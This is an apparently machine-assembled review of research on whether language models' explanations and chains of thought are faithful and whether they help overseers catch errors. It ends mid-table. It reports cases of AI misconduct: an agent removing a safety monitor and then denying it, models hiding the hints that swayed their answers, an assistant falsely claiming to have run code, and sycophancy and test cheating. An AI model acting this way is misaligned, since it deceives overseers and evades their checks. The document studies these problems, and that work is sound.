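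In the conversation tests, models given either kind of document scored at least as well as models given none. OpenAI's researchers suggest this may be simply because the documents made AI alignment a more prominent topic. In other experiments too, a model that behaves better after reading about good conduct may be responding to the topic and not to the reasons. The fall from 68% to 5% doesn't rule this out, but the comparison of the three specs largely does, since all of them discussed the same rules. The researchers also say that midtraining may make models better at recognising a test instead of making them behave better.

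### Values and rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The same argument for teaching reasons motivated the midtraining experiments, and here OpenAI applies it to a document that many people had seen as a set of rules.

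Organising the Model Spec around values doesn't teach them to a model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the values and follow the principles, and will share results later. Until then, its methods can't be compared with Anthropic's. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

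OpenAI measures how often its models comply with the Spec, and its earlier figures were 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Models that write a chain of thought generally complied more than faster models from around the same time, which fits the idea behind deliberative alignment. But the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from teaching reasons. Newer models also had an advantage because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones.

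In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that less has changed than the new structure suggests. He reads the five values as still being principles for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He also regrets that the revision removed or played down passages about kindness, curiosity and love for humanity, which OpenAI had treated as matters of style.

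His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show what the model should do when the values conflict. For instance, a request that is both dishonest and harmful doesn't show the model what to do when honesty would cause harm. To cover such cases, the Spec would need examples in which honesty and harm prevention support different answers, with an explanation of why one prevails.

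## Do a model's explanations say what drives its answers?

Written reasons can improve a model's answer or its training without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The small models trained on mazes found correct paths even after writing invalid searches. But an overseer who wants to predict what a model will do needs an accurate description. If an AI says it based its diagnosis on a normal scan but actually relied on a remark in the referral letter, a physician who believes the explanation will predict the AI's next answer badly, even if this diagnosis is correct.

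### Planted hints

The best-known test of faithfulness uses a planted hint. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model picks B only when the hint is there, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

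Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They showed that such hints systematically changed models' answers while the chains of thought never mentioned them, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

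Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. When a hint drove the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a successor to R1. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that invited the model to agree with someone's suggestion had one of the lowest rates, at 53.9%.

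The percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. Small differences between studies are therefore hard to interpret, but the choice of scoring method can't account for the 50-point difference between R1 and its successor.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that nobody asked the models to mention the hint in the final answer, which is usually much shorter. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

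The test has become less useful for the strongest models because it needs a model that hints can sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such models are becoming rarer. They also note that Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Some recent models remain easy to sway, however. In an experiment described below, hints changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 35% of questions. The test also covers only the influence that researchers planted. A model could mention the professor every time without helping readers predict how it would answer a slightly different question.

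### Predicting the answer to a similar case

Mayne and colleagues therefore measured simulatability, or how well explanations let an observer predict a model's other answers. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short profile of a patient, answers whether he has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, reads the profile of another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts the first model's answer about that patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

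The researchers tested 18 models this way, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used five models as predictors, including four of the 18. The test had 7,000 pairs of related questions from seven datasets on health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Most of the pairs came from real records, which avoids the medically impossible patients that researchers can create when they invent variations.

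A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, which means the predictor makes about 27% fewer errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

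All 18 models produced explanations that helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. These are the results for six of them, along with the share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong prediction:

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | Misled all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
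| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. The highest gain, 36.5%, came from a Gemma model with only 4 billion weights. Raising the reasoning setting from none to high made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations only slightly more useful and did not improve GPT-5.2's. For the Qwen models, whose full chains of thought were available, the explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the chains of thought did. This is perhaps because the explanations were about a fifth as long and the model had been asked to name what mattered.

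Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. The men die in both versions, so a preference for sparing women would predict both choices, while the stated principle predicts only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

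Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. For six of the smaller models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. The other datasets give little support to the idea that models hide their biases. In predicting income, for example, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the relevant facts.

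Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers collected many answers from two models and estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a gain of only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Each model's explanations produced a gain of about 35%, so randomness isn't the main reason they fell short.

### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

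An explanation can be useful for prediction simply because it is a sensible account of the answer. To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, a model's own explanations improved prediction more, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, even when the outside model was stronger.

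That is evidence of self-knowledge, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across the families, other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what a predictor learns from GPT-5.2's account of a heart patient could also have come from Gemini, which had no access to GPT-5.2's workings. Different models probably weigh factors such as chest pain and age in similar ways, so one model's explanation also helps predict another's answers.

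Part of the benefit also comes from correcting the predictors' bias: they tended to predict a different answer when a second patient differed from the first. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Predictors with little of this bias had less to gain. Calculated from the published accuracies, the normalised gain is about 34% for the weakest predictor and 23% for the strongest.

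Explanations can also lead a reader to the writer's conclusion when that conclusion is wrong. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested five reasoning models on calculating clinical values from patients' notes. Pairs of models agreed on about 25% of the answers at baseline and on up to 66% when they shared a chain of thought, even though the researchers had used another model to remove any stated answers from it. Some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning and 26% with the reasoning of a weaker model, OpenThinker-7B.

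Pal and colleagues call this consistency across models, which differs from faithfulness. A chain of thought that leads four other models to the same answer communicates an argument well, but the model that wrote it may have reached its answer some other way. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the researchers further trained a small DeepSeek model on these calculations, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%. In a small survey, 15 computing and healthcare researchers rated four kinds of chain of thought, and their ratings followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

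### Human readers

People gained much less from explanations than the predictor models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each person saw a question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, rather than the correct answer.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5%. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the same problem twice, since the predictions with explanations always came second. Even so, an overseer who felt that much surer after reading an explanation would be mostly wrong about how much it had helped.

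The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they included a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. After reading that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, one participant inferred that GPT-4 would not describe lunch as guaranteed for everyone. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned, and a vivid but irrelevant detail could mislead participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers give this as an example of an explanation that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

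On the same task, a weaker language model improved by an average of about 31 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a model may not help a person equally. The readers are only part of the reason this result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues. GPT-4 is much older than most of their 18 models, and a patient profile with a fixed list of features is easier to reason about than an open question on general knowledge.

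### Unexpected behaviour

People are most likely to want an explanation when a model does something odd. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to find such cases and their causes. It collects 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has a capable model look for unexpected behaviour. That model then edits the prompt, collects new replies and checks which edits make the behaviour more or less common.

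In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite its inputs' names, the function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than the first input, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names must have misled it.

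Karvonen and colleagues had two Qwen models each explain their own odd behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models and asked whether particular edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. The other models predicted just as well from the conversation alone. The researchers think their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. A model that classifies heart patients has a list of plausible reasons to choose from, but one that has misread a function without noticing may not know that the names caused the mistake.

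Looking inside the network didn't improve predictions either. The researchers tried three tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words or labelled concepts. They scored predictions by how often a case where the edit mattered got a higher probability than one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one of the tools. The tools often picked up the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now, though they expect the tools to be valuable where no experiment is possible.

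### Training models to mention what influenced them

If a model's explanations aren't faithful by default, training might make them so. Choosing what to reward is difficult, because rewarding explanations for how they look can make them match the model's behaviour less well. The more promising methods run the model again on a changed input and check whether its behaviour fits the explanation.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the planted-hint test into a training method:

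1. The researchers write two versions of each question, one with a hint and one without.
2. The model answers both versions, with a chain of thought.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the hint, along with the chain of thought and answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
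5. Fine-tuning makes the chains of thought that allowed correct predictions more probable, and the others less probable.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. They score the result as √(h × (1 − f)), where h is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator catches and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. A simulator that attributed every answer to the hint would score zero. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. On a set of logic questions, the simulator went from catching 12% of hint-driven answers to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%, so the model hadn't just learned to attribute every answer to the hint.

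In one test question, a woman said she had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. She asked whether that was wrong and added that she didn't think it was. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it a minor matter and answered no. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate, that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and that the answer was therefore no. A reader could now see that her opinion had decided the answer. The model still gave the answer she wanted because the training rewards it for reporting an influence, not for resisting it.

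The method worked much less well on more general questions. Another language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator had to predict the answers. Training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that improvement came from the model answering more predictably, not from better explanations. Training on hints also didn't carry over to the general questions, or vice versa.

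It also didn't carry over to hints against an option, such as a note marking an answer as incorrect. The score on these rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on hints in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. Both kinds of hint changed the model's answers about equally often, so a model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have done better on hints against an option. The model seems to have learned to recognise one kind of influence. It hadn't just memorised particular wordings, though, because the score of the largest model tested still rose from 35% to 70% on hints in favour of an option that were not part of the training.

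### Naming the words that matter

Another way to get training material is to measure what influences a model and then teach the model to report it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with short texts such as "I hate waking up early". They blanked out each word in turn and measured its influence as

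I(w) = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text without w)

If the model gives a 95% probability that the sentence is negative, and 40% after "hate" is removed, the influence of "hate" is 0.55. The researchers picked the most influential word in each text and fine-tuned two older models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, to name that word. In other versions of the training, the models learned to blank out the word or to replace it so that the answer would change.

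An explanation passed if editing the text to match it changed the model's answer. On sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to 26% for explanations that named a word, from 11% to 20% for those that blanked one out, and from 30% to 60% for those that replaced one. Training the models on correct answers to the original task produced no such improvement.

The trained model's 26% pass rate was fairly close to the most the method could teach it, because even the single words that the researchers had selected by measurement changed the answer in only about 30% of cases. When the model could name any number of words, its pass rate rose from 23% before training to 44% after. Training in one style of explanation also improved the others, and there were signs of transfer to other tasks. Doi and colleagues take this as evidence of a broader ability to explain, but a list of influential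 words is a narrow kind of explanation because it doesn't show how the model combined them.

### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments provide more varied training material than planted hints, because the causes they uncover come from ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 397 billion weights, on tens of thousands of questions about their own replies. Each question described an edit to the prompt and asked whether it would have changed the model's behaviour. CHIVE had already made each edit, so the researchers knew the correct answer.

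Both models became much better at this on conversations they hadn't trained on, including ones from a different source. They also improved on planted hints, which their training hadn't included. Before training, the smaller model always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict on a moral question. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never gave that answer before training, and afterwards gave it in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

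Training the models to write full explanations, which named the causes CHIVE had found and the experiments that supported them, was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at telling when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. When other models used the explanations to make predictions, the weaker readers did better than before, but the stronger ones did worse. The trained models had learned to describe specific experiments with great confidence, but often got the results wrong. Strong readers could have predicted well from the conversation, but they relied on the explanation instead.

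It is therefore easier to train a model to answer a narrow question about itself than to train it to give a good account of its behaviour. The narrow question is less useful, because someone has to think of the possible cause first, and could then often test it by editing the prompt.

The success on narrow questions doesn't show that the models were examining their own workings, either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical questions about Qwen, then repeated this with questions about Llama. Both times, the other model predicted as well as the one the questions were about. The models may have learned general facts about how a particular model behaves, which anyone could learn from enough examples.

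### Confessions and observers

Developers particularly want to know when a model has cheated or lied. In 2025, OpenAI published work on training models to confess to misbehaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out that this approach trains only one kind of report, an admission of fault. It also notes that an honest report can only be as good as the model's knowledge of itself, so a model that unknowingly misdescribes what it did will not confess to doing so.

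That paper instead gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an "observer" that uses the same weights as the user-facing assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. The observer's training tasks included predicting what the assistant would do next and working out which hidden instruction had shaped a reply. The training rewarded the observer only for accuracy about the assistant's behaviour, not for pleasing the user or defending what the assistant had written. In one conversation, the assistant claimed to have run code that it hadn't run, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the claim was false.

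The tests covered several kinds of misconduct that the observer hadn't trained on, such as giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The scores use the same scale as those for the activation tools, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Who judges the assistant's behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant, with equivalent training about itself | 0.877 |
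| Assistant, trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Assistant, asked directly with no extra training | 0.776 |

Of these options, the untrained assistant scored lowest, below a stranger reading the conversation. Training improved the assistant's reports considerably, and giving the job to a separate role improved the reports further. These scores are for immediate answers to two-option questions. When the observer wrote out its reasoning first, its best score fell to 0.823, though part of that drop comes from a different way of recording its answers.

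*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* attributes some of the observer's success to its access to the assistant's internal calculations. Two larger outside models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which seems to contradict the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that outside models predict equally well. But both also did worse than the outside model in the table, which had no such training, so they may have been poor judges or learned badly from the data. A fairer comparison would need outside models that benefit from the training, as Llama did when it learned to predict Qwen.

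## Do explanations help overseers catch mistakes?

Explanations help overseers catch a model's mistakes if overseers are better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones with an explanation than without. Being able to predict the model's answers isn't enough, because an overseer can do that without knowing which answers are wrong.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of that when the model is usually right, as with the physician who accepted every diagnosis. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything scores 90% without catching a single mistake. It's more useful to compare two rates:

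gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A reader who accepts every answer has a gap of 100% − 100% = 0. A reader who accepts 87% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has a gap of 57 points, despite scoring only 85% overall. An explanation that only makes people more trusting raises both rates and leaves the gap about the same.

Accepting wrong answers has practical consequences. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of them over a decade. They also mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

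### More confidence, little more discernment

Explanations reliably make people more confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 301 people read a model's answers and estimated the probability that each was right. Most lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves. The researchers calculated how often participants gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

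Readers scored about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities the models gave their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the models had information about their own reliability that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some readers saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", while others saw a short explanation or a long one of around 100 words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, where they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

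The wording mattered too. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure", which would be useful if models wrote it at the right times. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and in those cases readers were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers. But when readers had to choose an answer themselves, they did no better than before. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one. (The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by now.)

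Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
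|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. The increase was larger for right answers, but not by a statistically significant amount. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

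Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came on its own, 65% said they probably would, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, Theta generated the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. That drop is useful, but it comes from only three questions, and people still accepted most of the contradicted answers. It also suggests that polishing explanations could make mistakes harder to catch if developers remove the contradictions without fixing the answers.

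### Arguments for and against

People probably accept wrong answers partly because the explanations they see argue only for the answer. A model could also write the case against its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared this two-sided explanation with the alternatives. The participants, who were high-school graduates, judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

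DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers. Each person saw four right ones and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Post-hoc explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
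| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations are persuasive without being informative, and that only two-sided explanations really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this very well. The chain of thought made people accept far more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with two-sided explanations. Summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The paper also defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest, at 47%, for people who saw no explanation.

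People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, and that rate matters most when missing an error is worse than making a needless check. But they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be chance.

The effect may also depend on what the reader knows. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, 57% of judgements were correct with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. On problems whose solution they said they knew at once, the figures were 62% and 80%. There were few such problems, but it's plausible that a good counterargument makes some people doubt an answer they had recognised as right. Two-sided explanations can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the case against a wrong answer is usually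 stronger than the case against a right one. If a model argues equally well against both, readers just become more cautious.

People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found its explanations helpful. When they found a chain of thought helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right in 56% of their judgements, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

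### Do explanations expose errors that readers would have missed?

The gap between the two acceptance rates treats every answer alike, although some mistakes are obvious without any explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that allows for this. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who trained models on 18 datasets.) A rater first judges each answer without seeing the explanation. That sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The score, called balanced verifiability, is the average across the groups of the share judged correctly once the explanation is there:

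v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

A rater who accepts everything gets 0% in the two groups of wrong answers and 100% in the two groups of right ones, for a score of 50%, however accurate the model is. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions from MMLU, with three other language models as raters:

| Answer | Judgement without explanation | Correct with the model's explanation | Correct after outside fact-checking |
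|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 29.3% | 50.9% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 67.9% | 81.8% |
| Right | Rejected | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Right | Accepted | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 71.1% |

The first row contains the wrong answers that fooled raters when shown without an explanation, and adding the explanation exposed only 29% of them. The second row contains the wrong answers that raters rejected without an explanation but accepted 32% of the time with one. The procedure may account for part of that 32%, since raters could reason briefly about a bare answer but had to judge an explained one immediately.

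The researchers also ran a small test with people. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, without using paper or a calculator. They saw the model's working for half the answers. They were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on about 150 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements. The experiment found no benefit from explanations, but it isn't evidence of harm.

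These students had less to gain from explanations than most people, because the researchers admitted only those who passed a test of checking mathematical solutions. The language models used as raters were right 55% of the time when they had to judge a bare answer at once, without working through the problem. Adding the explanation raised that to 85%, but so did letting them reason for themselves without it. The explanation seems to have replaced reasoning that the raters could have done on their own.

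#### Better models, harder mistakes

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the most accurate models tended to have the lowest balanced verifiability, with most of the decline on wrong answers. Training had a similar effect on a single model. After developers trained a small model called Tulu to give replies people prefer, its explanations on school word problems exposed 60% of the errors that raters had missed, down from 72%.

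The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong explanations more fluent and therefore more convincing. It may also be that better models get the easy questions right and fail only on hard ones, so their remaining mistakes are subtler however fluent the explanation. Separating the two possibilities would require having a weaker and a stronger model explain the same mistake. The overseer of a better model has fewer mistakes to catch, but each one may be harder to spot. The ratings came from fairly small language models, so the pattern still needs testing with people.

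Changing the style of the explanations didn't solve the problem. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered the score on school word problems. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers a model was least confident about barely helped, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right. Steyvers and colleagues got better results from matching the wording to the model's confidence, but they had chosen questions to cover the whole range of confidence, which probably made it more informative than usual.

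Adding new information to the explanations did help. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare the answer with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrite the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 2 to 8 percentage points for all three models they tried. It didn't reliably work for factual questions, where other attempts may repeat the same mistake. For those, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark doubtful ones. The last column of the table shows the results. An overseer with a stronger model might do better to ask it the original question, but the experiment shows that readers can use warnings in an explanation.

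### A case where explanations helped

The best result for explanations comes from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments. ChatGPT-5's answers were right on six questions and wrong on four:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
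|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both rates, so they weren't merely persuasive. The second rate is demanding because students had to choose the right option as well as reject the AI's. Students given explanations did better than the AI's 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell how students would have done alone.

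Each group had 20 students judging the same four wrong answers, and corrections improved from 22 out of 80 to 38 out of 80. That's a sizeable difference, but with only four wrong answers, one or two obviously bad arguments could explain much of it. The paper also prints identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so it's unclear how reliable the difference in corrections is.

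The same researchers found nothing similar with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. People who read an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer. After they then saw an explanation, their accuracy was 49%, but they were more confident.

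Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference between the experiments matters, because the AI models changed along with the task. They suggest, among other things, that the form of the explanation has to suit the problem. An LSAT question is a short text, so a reader can compare an argument about it with the words on the page. A reader checking a sentence about rotating triangles has to turn it back into a picture.

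### When checking is cheaper than solving

That suggestion fits Fok and Weld's proposal that explanations improve decisions only when they let people check an answer with less effort than solving the problem would take. They give the example of a maze. A similar problem in computer science is to colour a map of n regions with three colours so that no neighbours match. There are 3ⁿ possible colourings to search through, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each border once.

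Twenty-nine published results offer a test of whether explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer. In five, the explanation let people do this, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, it didn't. Twenty-one of those showed no such benefit. In the remaining three, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

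The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results were published. The LSAT experiment shows how difficult that decision can be. Its expert explanations came from an earlier logical reasoning study, whose explanations Fok and Weld had classified as not allowing checking. Those explanations didn't help much in the new experiment either, but the AI's explanations of the same kind of question did. So whether people can check an answer may depend on the particular explanation as well as on the task.

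*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) provides a more direct test. Participants looked for errors in answers that an AI had drawn from documents. They had the full document, a few passages picked out by a simple search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, which let them see the evidence for themselves, people judged as well as with the full document, and faster. With the explanation they were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answer was long.

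The results of a fact-checking experiment were less clear-cut. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the AI's percentage certainty and could open two pieces of evidence with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. People then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research:

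| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
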